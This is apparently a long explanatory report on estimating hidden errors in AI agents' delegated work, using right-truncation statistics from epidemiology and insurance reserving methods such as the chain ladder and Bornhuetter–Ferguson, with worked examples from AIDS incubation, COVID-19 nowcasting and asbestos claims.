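The true latency can be only partly recovered from found errors. If a list of found errors includes each error's origin and discovery dates, an analyst can recover the shape of the latency distribution up to the longest latency the list could contain. But the list does not show how many errors take longer than that to find, and these may be the majority if the record began recently.

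In the kernel example, where the bugs had age a, the measured share fixed within a year was F(1)/F(a) instead of F(1). The standard correction for right truncation applies the same division to each error separately.

### Allowing for the age of each error

Let t be an error's latency and T the time from its origin to the date of analysis. (In the first section, T stood for the latency and this time was *a* − *o*.) T is the longest latency the error could have had and still be on the list. Of all errors with the same origin date, people have found a share F(T) so far, so the latencies of those on the list have the density

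f(t)/F(T), for t ≤ T

The likelihood is the product of these terms over all the found errors. The analyst picks a family of distributions, such as the gamma, and looks for the member that maximises the likelihood. Without the F(T), the likelihood would be the product of the f(t) alone, which is what standard software maximises when given a bug tracker's durations. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* sets out both versions for drug side effects, where the databases likewise contain only reported reactions.

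The difference is largest for recent errors. Suppose an error was made one month ago and found half a month later. If latency is exponential, f(t) is about seven times higher for a mean of 3 months than for a mean of 24 months, so under the uncorrected likelihood this error is strong evidence for the shorter mean. But f(t)/F(T) is almost exactly 1 for both means. Any error found within a month must have a latency of under a month, so the short latency isn't evidence for either mean.

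The formula does not include the growth rate r because it compares each error only with others of the same age. An analyst who divides by F(T) and then also adjusts for growth corrects the same bias twice. Charniga and colleagues advise against doing both because it makes the estimated mean too long.

The date of analysis needs some care if reporting is slow. On 31 December, the shop's bug tracker may lack errors found in December but not yet entered, so measuring T to that date would make it too long. The analyst could instead count only errors found by 30 November, since most of those should have been entered by 31 December. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, did this with deaths from COVID-19 in England. They had data up to 9 April 2020 but dropped deaths from the last four days, since about 80% of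 reports arrive within four days.

Left truncation changes the denominator too. Error A, from 10 March, could enter the tracker only if it lasted between 52 days (until 1 May) and 296 days (until 31 December), so its term is f(247)/(F(296) − F(52)).

### Counting down from the longest latency

Unlike the likelihood method, the reverse-time product-limit estimator doesn't require the analyst to choose a family of curves. The ordinary Kaplan–Meier estimator starts at age zero and works upwards, taking at each age the share of still-hidden errors that people find. The analyst can't calculate that share from a bug tracker because it has no rows for hidden errors. The reverse-time version starts at the longest latency and works down. At each latency u, it takes the errors with a latency of at most u and finds the share whose latency is exactly u. Those errors are all on the list, provided they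 were introduced at least u ago.

Let d(u) be the number of errors with latency u, and n(u) the number with a latency of at most u and a T of at least u. Then

F(t) = ∏ (1 − d(u)/n(u)), over all u greater than t

Requiring T to be at least u removes errors too young to have shown a latency of u. Seaman and colleagues trace the technique to a 1971 paper on quasars by the astronomer Lynden-Bell. Lagakos, Barraj and De Gruttola applied it to AIDS data in 1988, and Kalbfleisch and Lawless developed the theory further in 1989.

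In an example with eight found errors, the (latency, T) pairs in months are (1,2), (1,5), (2,3), (2,8), (3,10), (4,9), (6,11) and (9,12). The plain mean latency is 3.5 months.

| Latency u | d(u) | n(u) | 1 − d(u)/n(u) | F(u) | Share with latency u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 1.000 | 25.0% |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.750 | 18.8% |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.563 | 14.1% |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.422 | 10.5% |
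| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.316 | 15.8% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.158 | 15.8% |

In the first row, only four of the eight errors are old enough to have had a latency of nine months. One of them did, so the estimator gives that latency a share of a quarter, instead of the eighth it has in the plain mean. The estimator splits the remaining three-quarters among the shorter latencies in the same way, starting with the next row. Weighting each latency by its share gives a corrected mean of about 4.7 months.

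This figure is rough because there are so few errors. Without the nine-month error, the corrected mean would be 3.3 months. The estimated share of errors found within six months is 75%, with a 95% interval from 13% to 96% using the confidence limits that Seaman and colleagues give. More errors would help only if they are old. A tracker with thousands of errors from this spring and five from two years ago gives a very uncertain F(t) at every latency, because F(t) at each latency is a product that includes the factors from all longer latencies.

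Seaman and colleagues therefore suggest starting the product at a shorter latency, one that enough cases have had time to reach. In the English data, the longest possible delay was 64 days, but only 15 of the 304 people could have had a delay of more than 34 days, so they started at 31. Starting at 31 days makes the curve steadier but limits it to delays of up to 31 days.

Analysts can also use the reverse-time approach to compare groups. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1991), in *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times*, built regression models on the reverse-time hazard, the share d(u)/n(u) in the formula above. Ignoring truncation can hide a real difference between groups or create a false one. In a simulation in the *coxrt vignette*, a guide to software for right-truncated data, two groups have hazards that differ more than sevenfold, but their observed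 delays look almost identical when the record is much shorter than the typical delay.

### Latencies longer than the record

The table gives F(9) = 1, but the data can't show that people find every error within nine months. The oldest of the eight errors is 12 months old, so no error with a latency of 13 months could have been on the list, however common such errors are. Even latencies between 9 and 12 months could have appeared for at most three of the errors. The table therefore estimates F(t)/F(12), the share found within t months among errors that are found within a year.

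The likelihood has the same limitation. If the true F were half as high at every latency up to 12 months, f would be half as high too, and every ratio f(t)/F(T) would stay the same. Errors that nobody would ever find don't affect these ratios, for the same reason. So the list fits equally well whether 100%, 50%, or 5% of errors surface within a year.

Fitting a gamma or an exponential distribution gives an estimate of the true latency, but beyond the range of the data the estimate depends on the choice of curve. An exponential distribution fitted to the same eight errors, with the correction, has a mean of about 23 months. For latencies up to 12 months, its mean is 5.5 months, close to the 4.7 in the table. The overall mean is much higher because the fitted curve places 59% of errors beyond 12 months, where there are no data. The 95% interval for the overall mean starts at 2.8 months and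 has no upper limit.

Seaman and colleagues' English data show the same problem with a larger sample. The 304 people died an average of 7.1 days after their symptoms began, and only 2% took more than 30 days. The researchers fitted a gamma and a lognormal distribution, each in four ways, and their estimates of the share of eventual deaths that take more than 30 days ranged from 21% to 88%. The lognormal gave longer delays than the gamma each time, although the two were much closer when the researchers compared only delays of up to 31 days. A good fit to the observed delays is therefore little reason to trust a distribution's estimates of longer ones.

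### How long does AIDS take to develop?

The best-known example comes from the 1980s, when researchers were trying to estimate how long HIV takes to cause AIDS. The date of infection was unknown for most patients, but it was usually known for those infected by a blood transfusion. In the United States, these patients entered the data only when they developed AIDS. The data therefore resembled a bug tracker, with the transfusion corresponding to the introduction of a bug and the diagnosis to its discovery.

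Medley, Anderson and Cox (1987), in *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion*, estimated a mean of 8.2 years for people aged 5 to 59, 5.5 years for older people and 2.0 years for children under five. They mention a recent statistical estimate of 4.5 years, with wide confidence limits, and a rougher one of 15 years. Published means differed more than threefold within about a year, although nobody thought the disease had changed.

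The AIDS data covered too short a period to settle the question. One commonly used version includes only patients who had developed AIDS by 30 June 1986. The *coxrt vignette* points out that patients infected from January 1983 onwards could appear in it only if their incubation period was no longer than 3.5 years. That limit is less than half the mean incubation period Medley and colleagues reported for adults.

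Several more years of data did not remove the difficulty. Roberts and Dangerfield (1991), in *System Dynamics and Statistics*, used data through June 1990 on 2,093 American cases from transfusions between 1978 and 1988. They estimated the number of infections and the incubation period together, and measured fit by the sum of squared differences between expected and reported cases.

| Distribution | Mean incubation | Sum of squares | Infected transfusions to March 1985 |
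|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 8.9 years | 3,315 | 2,016 |
| Erlang type 2 (gamma with α = 2) | 19.8 years | 3,334 | 3,506 |
| Erlang type 3 (gamma with α = 3) | 10.9 years | 3,436 | 1,890 |
| Normal | 14.3 years | 4,250 | 8,715 |

The first two fits differ by less than 1%, but one mean is more than twice the other. Roberts and Dangerfield explained that the data can't distinguish many infections with long incubations from a few with short ones. They doubted the Weibull result because the data already included 1,986 infected transfusions from before screening began, which would leave almost nobody still to fall ill. But they also thought their model might be reducing infections too quickly before screening, and they called their results early.

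Estimates from European data had a similar problem. *Transfusion-associated AIDS cases in Europe* (1991) gives a median incubation period for adults of 6.5 to 11 years, depending on the distribution used and on whether the analysis included diagnoses through 1987 or through 1988. Part of the difference between the two cutoffs may reflect a real change in incubation, because more patients were receiving treatment before they developed AIDS.

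By then researchers also had evidence from following groups of people in San Francisco over time. Roberts and Dangerfield cite work by Bacchetti and Moss on these groups that suggested a mean of up to 10 or 11 years. The shop's follow-up file is the equivalent for software, since it keeps items in which nobody has found an error. When a bug tracker's mean latency is 9 months under one curve and 20 months under another, that sort of evidence is more useful than a better curve.

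### Does it help to know the volume of work?

Epidemiologists usually can't see infections happen, but a team that delegates work to agents can look up how many changes they made each month. If the number of errors is proportional to the number of changes, the analyst can use undiscovered errors as well as discovered ones to estimate latency.

In a small example adapted from Seaman and colleagues, every error surfaces either in the month it was made or in the next month. By the end of May, people have found 20 errors from April, ten in April itself and ten in May, and no errors from May. The f(t)/F(T) likelihood gives an estimate of one-half for the share of errors that surface in the first month. But if the agents made as many errors in May as in April, about ten of the May errors should have surfaced already. Including the assumption that both months had equally many errors lowers the best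 estimate to one-third.

An analyst who assumes a constant error rate can mistake an improvement in quality for longer latency. Perhaps the agents made no errors in May because the team had switched to a better model, in which case one-half would be the right answer.

When the assumption holds, it makes the estimate considerably more precise. Seaman and colleagues calculated the precision of the estimated mean for gamma-distributed delays and exponential growth. Ignoring the pattern of growth lost as much precision as discarding up to a third of the sample, or up to 42% if the analyst knew the exact growth rate. But Kalbfleisch and Lawless had shown that this advantage disappears if the volume of first events can follow any pattern, so the extra precision comes from what the analyst assumes about the number of errors made.

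A wrong growth rate can distort the estimate more than ignoring growth does. Seaman and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to the English data on time from onset to death. When they estimated the growth rate from the same data, they got 0.11 a day and a mean delay of 19 days. When they used 0.14, a figure from earlier work on deaths in China, the mean was 36 days. The fit was also considerably worse, so in this case the problem was detectable from the data.

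Published measures of growth in AI-written code imply doubling times from six weeks to ten months, so an analyst who puts one of them into the model could get almost any latency estimate. It's safer to use the team's own monthly counts of changes and to check the result against the f(t)/F(T) likelihood, which needs no growth rate.

### When the origin date is uncertain

Both t and T depend on the origin date. Error D, from the first half of June, has a latency of 66 to 80 days, and its T on 31 December is between 199 and 213 days. Picking 8 June as the origin date would give D an exact latency that nobody knows. To adjust for interval censoring, the analyst can replace f(t) in the likelihood with F(80) − F(66), the probability that the latency falls in that interval.

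For D the uncertainty in T matters little, because an error of that age is probably near the flat part of F. For an error made last month it can matter a lot. Park and colleagues derive a fuller formula, which averages the numerator and the denominator over the possible origin dates:

∫ g(x) [F(s₂ − x) − F(s₁ − x)] dx / ∫ g(x) F(a − x) dx

Here x is a possible origin date, g(x) is how likely it is within the known interval, s₁ and s₂ are the earliest and latest possible discovery dates, and *a* is the date of analysis. If the volume of work is growing, later origin dates in the interval are more likely. The difference is usually slight when the interval is a fortnight. But if an analyst can only narrow the origin to a year, and volume doubled several times in that year, treating all dates as equally likely is a serious mistake.

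Researchers can easily make the interval too narrow. If a tracker records only months, an error made in March and found in April could have a latency anywhere from almost zero to almost two months. Park and colleagues note that many researchers allow for the uncertainty in only one of the two dates, which here would give an interval of one to two months. Ignoring the uncertainty altogether usually makes latencies seem more varied than they are, which distorts the tail of the fitted curve.

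### How well do the corrections work?

Park and colleagues tested ten methods on simulated epidemics in which they knew the true delays. The delays were lognormal with means of 3.6, 5.9 and 8.3 days, and infections had one of five growth rates, from -0.2 to 0.2 a day. For each combination, they sampled 200 cases in which both events had happened within 30 days of the start, and repeated this 20 times. A second set of simulations followed a whole epidemic wave, with samples of 10 to 400 cases on days 15, 30, 45 and 60.

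The methods that handled both truncation and uncertain dates came close to the true values in most settings. The best method overall estimates the exact time of each event along with the delay distribution, and divides by F(T). A simpler version, which uses only the interval for the delay, was slightly worse but needed about a tenth of the computation.

Methods that corrected for only truncation or only uncertain dates did worse than no correction at all, because the two biases partly cancel during fast growth. Leaving out the most recent ten days of infections, a common shortcut, did better than these partial corrections but still gave biased results. For software errors with a mean latency of 24 months, a team using this shortcut would have to discard several years of recent work before truncation stopped mattering, and most teams have not been using agents for that long.

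Even the best methods performed poorly when growth was fast and delays were long. In the hardest fixed-growth simulation, infections doubled every 3.5 days and the mean delay was 8.3 days, or about 2.4 doubling times. If the volume of AI work doubles every six months and the mean latency is 24 months, the latency is four doubling times, so fast-growing AI work may well be outside the range in which anyone has shown these methods to be reliable.

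All the methods also assumed that the delay distribution stayed the same. This assumption failed in Park and colleagues' real example, the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 in Sierra Leone. Truncation shortened the observed mean time from symptoms to a test by about half a day during the fastest growth, but the true mean itself rose from around five days to around seven over the epidemic and then fell. An analyst can check for such changes by testing whether t and T are related among the found errors, after allowing for truncation. *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* reports no strong evidence of a relation in the American transfusion data. However, this test covers only latencies short enough to be in the record.

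Charniga and colleagues recommend fitting several distributions and comparing them. They advise against plotting a fitted curve directly over the raw delays, because the delays are truncated and the curve is not. The analyst should first simulate delays from the fitted curve, with the same truncation and rounding of dates, and then compare these with the raw delays. A published estimate should include the mean and spread of the delays, intervals for both, the sample size and the number of cases over time. For errors in delegated work, the number of cases over time would be the number of found errors that originated in each month, preferably alongside the volume of work.

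The end date of the data belongs there too, since T depends on it. *Incubation Period and Serial Interval of Mpox in 2022 Global Outbreak* re-examined earlier studies and could correct the estimates from two that gave this date, but not from two others that left it out.

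## How do insurers estimate claims that have not been reported?

An insurer closing its accounts on 31 December owes money for accidents that nobody has told it about yet. It sets aside a reserve for these claims, which are called "incurred but not reported", or IBNR. According to the Bank of England's *From magnifying glass to drone*, supervisors calculate this reserve by subtracting the reserves for reported claims from the estimated cost of all claims. Insurers must make this estimate. In their 1972 paper *The Actuary and IBNR*, Bornhuetter and Ferguson quote a New York law that requires reserves for losses "whether reported or unreported".

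Their methods carry over to errors with a change of vocabulary.

| Insurance | Delegated work |
|---|---|
| Accident | Error |
| Report of the claim | Discovery |
| Accident year | Quarter of origin |
| Premiums, or policies in force | Number of work items |
| Claims per policy | Errors per work item |
| Claims incurred but not reported | Hidden errors that someone will eventually find |

The second row is the loosest match. A driver usually knows about a crash at once, and the delay comes from being slow to tell the insurer, whereas an error stays hidden mostly because nobody knows about it. Bornhuetter and Ferguson also wanted IBNR to cover known claims that end up costing more than expected. The equivalent would be a known software fault that corrupted more records than first thought. The calculations below leave this out because they only count errors.

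### The chain ladder

The chain ladder is arguably the most widely used reserving method, according to *Mack's estimator motivated by large exposure asymptotics in a compound Poisson setting* (2023). It starts from a triangle of counts. Suppose a company has recorded the date of each change its agents made over a year. At the end of December, it counts the errors found so far, grouped by the quarter in which the agents made them.

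| Errors made in | Found by end of same quarter | By end of 2nd quarter | By end of 3rd quarter | By end of 4th quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 40 | 70 | 85 | 90 |
| April–June | 60 | 105 | 128 | |
| July–September | 90 | 158 | | |
| October–December | 140 | | | |

The counts are cumulative, so of the errors made in January–March, people had found 40 by the end of March and 70 by the end of June. The empty cells lie in the future. To fill them in, the analyst works out how much the count usually grows from one column to the next, using only the rows that have reached both columns:

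- from the first column to the second, (70 + 105 + 158)/(40 + 60 + 90) = 1.753
- from the second to the third, (85 + 128)/(70 + 105) = 1.217
- from the third to the fourth, 90/85 = 1.059

Insurers then multiply each row's latest count by all of that row's remaining factors. For October–December, the combined factor is 1.753 × 1.217 × 1.059, or 2.259.

| Errors made in | Found so far | Multiplier | Estimated total | Still to be found |
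|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 90 | 1.000 | 90 | 0 |
| April–June | 128 | 1.059 | 136 | 8 |
| July–September | 158 | 1.289 | 204 | 46 |
| October–December | 140 | 2.259 | 316 | 176 |
| All | 516 | | 745 | 229 |

(The rows don't quite add up to the totals because of rounding.) The company has found 516 errors and should expect about 745 in all. Of the errors found so far, 64% were found in the same quarter the agents made them. The estimated share for all 745 is 44%.

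The chain ladder is the reverse-time product-limit estimator from the previous section in another form. The share found by the end of the third quarter, 85/90, is 1 − 5/90, where 5 is d(u) and 90 is n(u). But actuaries usually run the chain ladder on a spreadsheet of totals, which makes it easy to combine data that should be kept separate.

Bornhuetter and Ferguson give the example of an insurer that puts private and commercial motor claims in one triangle. If commercial claims take longer to develop and that business grows faster, the combined factors are out of date. A company that counts errors in simple and complex changes together could have the same problem. Suppose agents make 100 errors a quarter in simple changes, and people find 80% of them in the same quarter and the rest in the next. In complex changes, agents make 10, 20 and 40 errors in three successive quarters, and people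 find only 20% in the same quarter and the rest in the next. Using a combined triangle, the company would estimate that 34 of the errors made in the newest quarter are still to be found, when the true number is 52. Two separate triangles would give the right number, but splitting the data too finely leaves too few errors in each triangle.

### What happens after the fourth quarter?

The January–March row has a multiplier of 1 only because the triangle stops there. The estimate of 745 errors includes only those expected to be found by the end of the fourth quarter, counting the quarter of origin as the first. Errors that take longer to find are missing from every row's estimate. To include them, actuaries multiply all the rows by a tail factor, which must come from outside the triangle or from a curve fitted to the factors inside it.

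In this triangle, the growth in each step (75%, 22%, 6%) is a little over a quarter of the growth in the step before. If that continued, the tail factor would be about 1.02 and the total roughly 760. But in Qu's data on the Linux kernel, developers had fixed only 57% of the bugs within a year. With a tail that slow, the factor would be 1/0.57, or about 1.75, and the total about 1,300. The triangle does not rule this out. A company with one year of records has much the same problem as the AIDS researchers of 1987, and its choice of tail factor can affect the estimate more than all the counts it has collected.

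The company can check the triangle's forecast. By the end of March, people should have found about 105 more errors from October–December, 34 from July–September and 8 from April–June, or 147 in all. Bornhuetter and Ferguson recommend checking such forecasts against actual results at least once a quarter. Any error from the previous January–March that people find in the new quarter would be the company's first direct evidence about the tail.

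### Mack's standard error

For decades the chain ladder gave a number without any measure of its uncertainty. Mack (1993), an actuary at the reinsurer Munich Re, supplied a simple formula for one. It rests on three assumptions, which *Bootstrap Consistency for the Mack Bootstrap* (2023) sets out formally. In terms of errors, they are:

- the expected count in the next column is the current count times a factor that is the same for every row
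- the variance of the next count is proportional to the current count
- the rows are independent of each other

The formula adds together two kinds of uncertainty. The first, which actuaries call process uncertainty, is the chance variation in future discoveries that would remain even if the analyst knew the true factors. The second is parameter estimation error, which arises because the factors are estimated from a few rows. *A Note on the Generalized Cape Cod Reserving Method* (2026) calls the estimate of parameter estimation error Mack's main achievement.

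Mack's method estimates the noise in the data from how much the rows differ. In the invented triangle, the growth factors from the first column to the second are almost identical (1.750, 1.750 and 1.756), so the formula gives a standard error of only about two on the 229 errors still to be found. That is far too small to believe. If errors arose and came to light independently, so that the counts followed a Poisson distribution, the standard error would be about 35. Much of the 35 comes from the last factor, 90/85, which depends on just five late discoveries. Real counts would rarely be this smooth, but a team with only three or four rows can get a misleadingly small figure by luck.

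Mack's formula also takes the assumptions as given. *Measuring the Variability of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (1997) warns that the chain ladder only seems to be free of assumptions, and provides tests for some of them, including one for changes that affect a whole calendar year. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) compares the method's predictions with known outcomes for two sets of insurance payments. For accident insurance, the reserve was 5% too low, well within Mack's standard error. For liability insurance, where claims usually take longer, it was 27% too low, which is more than two standard errors. Part of the shortfall came from claims that nobody had yet reported.

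A later paper by Mack, *The Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates*, shows how to include a tail factor in the calculation, but the analyst still has to supply the factor.

### Starting from the volume of work

More than three-quarters of the errors still to be found in the example come from October–December. The chain ladder multiplies the 140 errors already found from those months by 1.259 to predict 176 more. If someone had happened to find another 30 in one carelessly done batch, the count would have been 170 and the prediction would have risen to 214.

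The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method avoids this by using the volume of business. Suppose the agents made 1,000 changes in January–March, then 1,500, 2,250 and 3,000 in the next three quarters. The chain-ladder totals for the first three quarters are each about 9 errors per 100 changes, so the analyst might expect 270 errors in the newest quarter's changes before looking at any of them. If people find 44.3% of errors in the quarter of origin, as the factors imply, then 55.7% of the 270, or about 150, are still to be found. Adding the 140 already found gives 290, compared with the chain ladder's 316.

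The batch of 30 raises this total by 30 and leaves the 150 unchanged. A third approach would take the 270 as exact and subtract the errors found so far, so the batch would lower the number still hidden from 130 to 100. When an early count is unusually high, the chain ladder assumes that the quarter contains more errors than usual, subtraction assumes that people have found them sooner, and the Bornhuetter–Ferguson method assumes that the excess is due to chance. The assumption of chance is probably the safest when the count is small.

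In the paper's example, people had reported an estimated 60.6% of the losses from 1971 accidents by the end of that year. Expected losses of $7.6 million therefore implied a reserve of $2.99 million for unreported losses. Estimating total losses from the $4.25 million already reported would have given a reserve of $2.76 million. Bornhuetter and Ferguson advised using expected losses when in doubt, especially for new, volatile or long-tail lines of business. Fast-growing work by AI agents fits all three descriptions.

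They also show how growth magnifies a mistake about how late claims will arrive. An insurer whose premiums grow 30% a year sees $200,000 more in late claims than it expected, because claims from one old accident year have begun to arrive later. A simple rule that scales up last year's late claims gives a reserve of $1.95 million. The right figure is $3.04 million, because the same delay will affect the younger accident years too, and each is 30% larger than the one before. For a team whose agents' output doubles every six months, a few unexpected discoveries among its oldest errors could therefore mean many more hidden ones in recent work.

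The Cape Cod method, a closely related method, estimates the expected error rate from the same triangle. It multiplies each quarter's number of changes by the share of that quarter's errors expected to have been found by now. Here, the results add up to the equivalent of about 5,490 fully checked changes. Dividing the 516 errors found by 5,490 gives a rate of 9.4 errors per 100 changes. At that rate, about 157 errors from the newest quarter are still to be found.

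Neither version works well after a sudden change in quality. If the company switched to a better model in October and the true rate halved, the newest quarter would contain 135 errors, and people would have found about 60 of them. The chain ladder would correctly predict 75 more, while a Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimate with the old rate would still predict 150. So a team should probably calculate both and investigate any large difference.

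### From quarters to days

Grouping errors by quarter also discards information. By the end of December, an error made on 1 October has had three months to be found, but one made on 30 December has had only a day. This doesn't distort the chain ladder's estimates as long as work is spread over each quarter in the same way, as it is with steady growth. But if most of the newest quarter's work was done in its last few weeks, the usual multiplier would be too low.

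Crevecoeur and colleagues avoid the problem by modelling each day separately. In their model, the number of accidents on day t follows a Poisson distribution with mean λₜ. Each accident is reported on a later day s with probability pₜ,ₛ, independently of the others. Sorting Poisson events at random in this way, which statisticians call thinning, leaves a Poisson count in each group. So the number of accidents that happen on day t and reach the insurer on day s is itself Poisson, with mean λₜpₜ,ₛ. The best estimate of λₜ is then

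(accidents from day t reported so far) / (probability that an accident from day t has been reported by now)

For errors, the estimated total is the number found divided by the probability of having been found. If people have found six errors from a day in November, and errors of that age have a 40% chance of having been found, the agents probably made about 15 that day and nine are still hidden. Crevecoeur and colleagues substitute this estimate into the likelihood, which reduces it to the likelihood for right-truncated delays, the same f(t)/F(T) as in the previous section. They therefore make no assumption about how the number of accidents changes from day to day.

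The estimate is unreliable for the last few days, when the probability is close to zero. If only 2% of errors are expected to have been found so far, finding one would imply a total of 50, and finding none would imply there were none. Crevecoeur and colleagues therefore waited five days before calculating, as insurers usually do anyway.

They tested the model on a Dutch liability insurer's 506,235 claims from July 1996 to August 2009. People seldom reported accidents at weekends or on public holidays, so the model gave each day its own weight. It also allowed for customers rounding dates, such as by saying that an accident happened exactly two weeks ago. Using only what the insurer knew by 5 September 2004, the model predicted that 2,012.7 accidents had happened but not been reported by 31 August. The true number, as known five years later, was 2,049, so the prediction was less than 2% too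 low.

This result is encouraging, but a software team would have a much harder task. The model was fitted to 274,187 claims over eight years, a period many times longer than most of the delays. In simulations with about 100 accidents a day, the predictions were typically off by around 3%. With two accidents a day, they were typically off by 20% or more, even though the researchers gave the model the correct form of the delay distribution. For most of its year, the invented company found fewer than two errors a day.

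The simulations also show when the daily model is worth the extra work. When the number of accidents was steady, the yearly chain ladder did about as well as the daily model. When bad weather made the number fluctuate, the chain ladder was wrong by more than 10% in over half the simulations, while the daily model was hardly affected. After customers gained a way to report claims online, the chain ladder was wrong by 7% to 12% on average because its factors still reflected the older, slower reporting pattern.

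### Why asbestos estimates were so far out

Insurers can ignore accidents that nobody ever reports, as Crevecoeur and colleagues do, but an unreported error can go on doing damage. Accident victims also have a reason to report, because insurers pay only those who claim. Nobody has to look for errors in finished work, and a customer who is overcharged by a few cents has little reason to complain. Reporting patterns in insurance should therefore be more stable than discovery patterns in delegated work, but they can still change a great deal.

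The best-documented case is asbestos, which causes mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears decades after exposure. In 2004 a working party of British actuaries estimated the cost of future claims from forecasts of mesothelioma deaths, assuming that about a third of deaths would continue to lead to an insurance claim. Ball, Beard and colleagues (2009), in *UK Asbestos Working Party Update 2009*, found that deaths were close to the forecast, but claims for 2004–2008 cost £924 million instead of the expected £396–437 million. The main reason was that the share of sufferers who claimed had risen to nearly two-thirds. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2010) said nobody had expected this rise in 2004.

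The working party raised its estimate of future costs from £4.7 billion to £11.3 billion. The higher share of sufferers claiming accounted for £3.7 billion of the increase, while revised forecasts of deaths added only £0.6 billion. Extending the forecast by ten years added another £1.7 billion. Ball and colleagues found no single cause for the higher share claiming. News coverage of court cases and information online had made people more aware that they could claim, and earlier diagnosis let more of them give evidence while alive.

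The new estimate was too high. It assumed that the share of people claiming would keep rising, but the share levelled off. According to Weightmans' *UK actuaries revise asbestos predictions*, the working party later cut the estimated cost of future mesothelioma claims by about 40%, partly for this reason and partly because new forecasts had deaths falling faster after their peak.

Estimates of US insurers' asbestos losses rose for years and have not come back down. AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, put the industry's eventual losses at $40 billion in 1997 and $65 billion in 2001, according to Insurance Journal's *A.M. Best Foresees Asbestos, Environmental Losses* (2001). It raised the estimate to $75 billion in 2009, according to Altonji's *Asbestos and Pollution* (2010), and to $85 billion in 2012, according to Claims Journal (2012). A further 18% increase, reported in Pinsent Masons'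 *US insurers' expected asbestos liability to increase, says agency*, took it to $100 billion. The estimate was still $100 billion in AM Best's *Asbestos & Environmental Reserves Continue on a Steady Decline* (December 2025), although new losses rose 37% in 2024. Because these estimates are in dollars, they reflect larger court awards as well as late claims. Still, the 1997 estimate was less than half the current one, even though people had been suing over asbestos for decades and insurers had a strong incentive to get the number right.

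Actuaries mostly couldn't use the chain ladder for asbestos claims. Madigan and Metzner explain in *Reserving for Asbestos Liabilities* that workers breathed in the dust over many years, so a claim has no accident year and doesn't belong in any particular row of a triangle. They recommend estimating each known defendant company's liability separately, with help from the staff who handle its claims, and making a separate allowance for defendants nobody has identified yet. Some errors in delegated work also lack a clear origin date, such as when a design becomes unsafe through dozens of small edits. Asking the engineers which parts of the system they worry about may be more useful than forcing a date onto each of these errors.

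### Reserving for AI agents

No insurer yet has a useful triangle of claims caused by AI agents. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) reports that there is little loss data so far on AI claims in liability insurance, where claims are slow to emerge. Much of the risk is in ordinary policies whose wording doesn't mention AI. Howden Re's *AI liability in casualty* (2026) points out that the same loss could become a cyber, professional or product liability claim depending on the facts, so claims will be spread across several triangles when they do arrive.

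Insurers usually offer limited cover and extend it as claims accumulate. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) doubt that waiting for data will help with AI agents, because they expect models built on past claims to lag behind agents that change every few months. They propose using agents' scores in performance tests as a substitute for claims history. In a Bornhuetter–Ferguson calculation, these scores could supply the expected error rate for a new AI model's work before anyone has found an error in it. The calculation also needs the share of errors still to be found, which the scores could not supply because a test with known answers reveals errors immediately.

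Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, also begin without closed claim histories. They estimate a loss for each task from the agent's log of actions, the customer's assets and the terms of the policy. In a simulated portfolio, this cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per task, though the researchers used their own rules to generate the "true" losses. On 5,000 real coding logs, their risk score was only modestly better than chance at telling failures from successes (0.637 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1). Their loss formula covers the likelihood and size of a claim, but not how long it takes to appear.

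They do give a formula for a problem that the chain ladder and the Poisson model both assume doesn't exist. Thousands of agents may run on the same model, so one flaw can produce the same error in many places at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance each quarter that a bad model update raises the error rate from 9 to 30 per 100 changes. Their formula then gives the quarter's error rate a standard deviation of at least 6.3 per 100 changes, however many changes the agents make. The errors would probably be found together too, since an engineer who finds one will search for the rest. A triangle might then show almost no discoveries for several quarters, followed by hundreds in a week.

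## How do epidemiologists count recent cases before the reports arrive?

Epidemiologists use nowcasting, which estimates how many cases have already occurred from the reports received so far. *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* (McGough, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to insurers' methods for estimating claims that customers have not yet reported. Health officials usually work to a shorter timetable than insurers and may need a figure every day. They mainly want to know whether cases are rising or falling.

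### Why the latest weeks seem to fall

A chart of cases by the date people fell ill usually drops at the right-hand end, even in the middle of an outbreak, because many of the latest cases have not yet reached the database. *Nowcasting Covid-19 statistics reported with delay* (2020), which uses Swedish data, warns that this makes the situation always seem to be improving.

In November 2021 the German government tied its COVID-19 restrictions to the number of people per 100,000 who had tested positive in the past seven days and who went to hospital, with thresholds at 3, 6 and 9. Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*, found that the figure published on the day included only 50–60% of the hospitalisations that would eventually count towards it. After two weeks it included about 85%, and corrections made after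 day 70 still added more than 3%. The rules used the first published figure and ignored the corrections. That figure was over 75% complete in Bremen but under 50% complete in Hamburg, so a first figure of 3 meant a final figure below 4 in Bremen but above 6, the next threshold, in Hamburg.

With errors, the false decline can last for years. Suppose agents have long made 100 errors every month, and the hazard of detection is constant, with a mean latency of 24 months. A chart of detected errors by month of origin would show 2 for the latest month, 41 for the month a year earlier and 64 for the month two years earlier. A manager could easily conclude that the agents had become far more reliable.

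### Two delays in error data

Two delays pass before an analyst can count an error. Error A in the shop's bug tracker took 247 days from origin to discovery and another 21 from discovery to report. Which delay matters depends on the date used for the chart.

| Chart counts errors by | Missing from the latest bars | A rise could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Origin date | Hidden errors, and errors found but not yet reported | More errors made |
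| Discovery date | Errors found but not yet reported | More errors made earlier, or faster discovery |
| Report date | Nothing | Either of these, or staff clearing a backlog |

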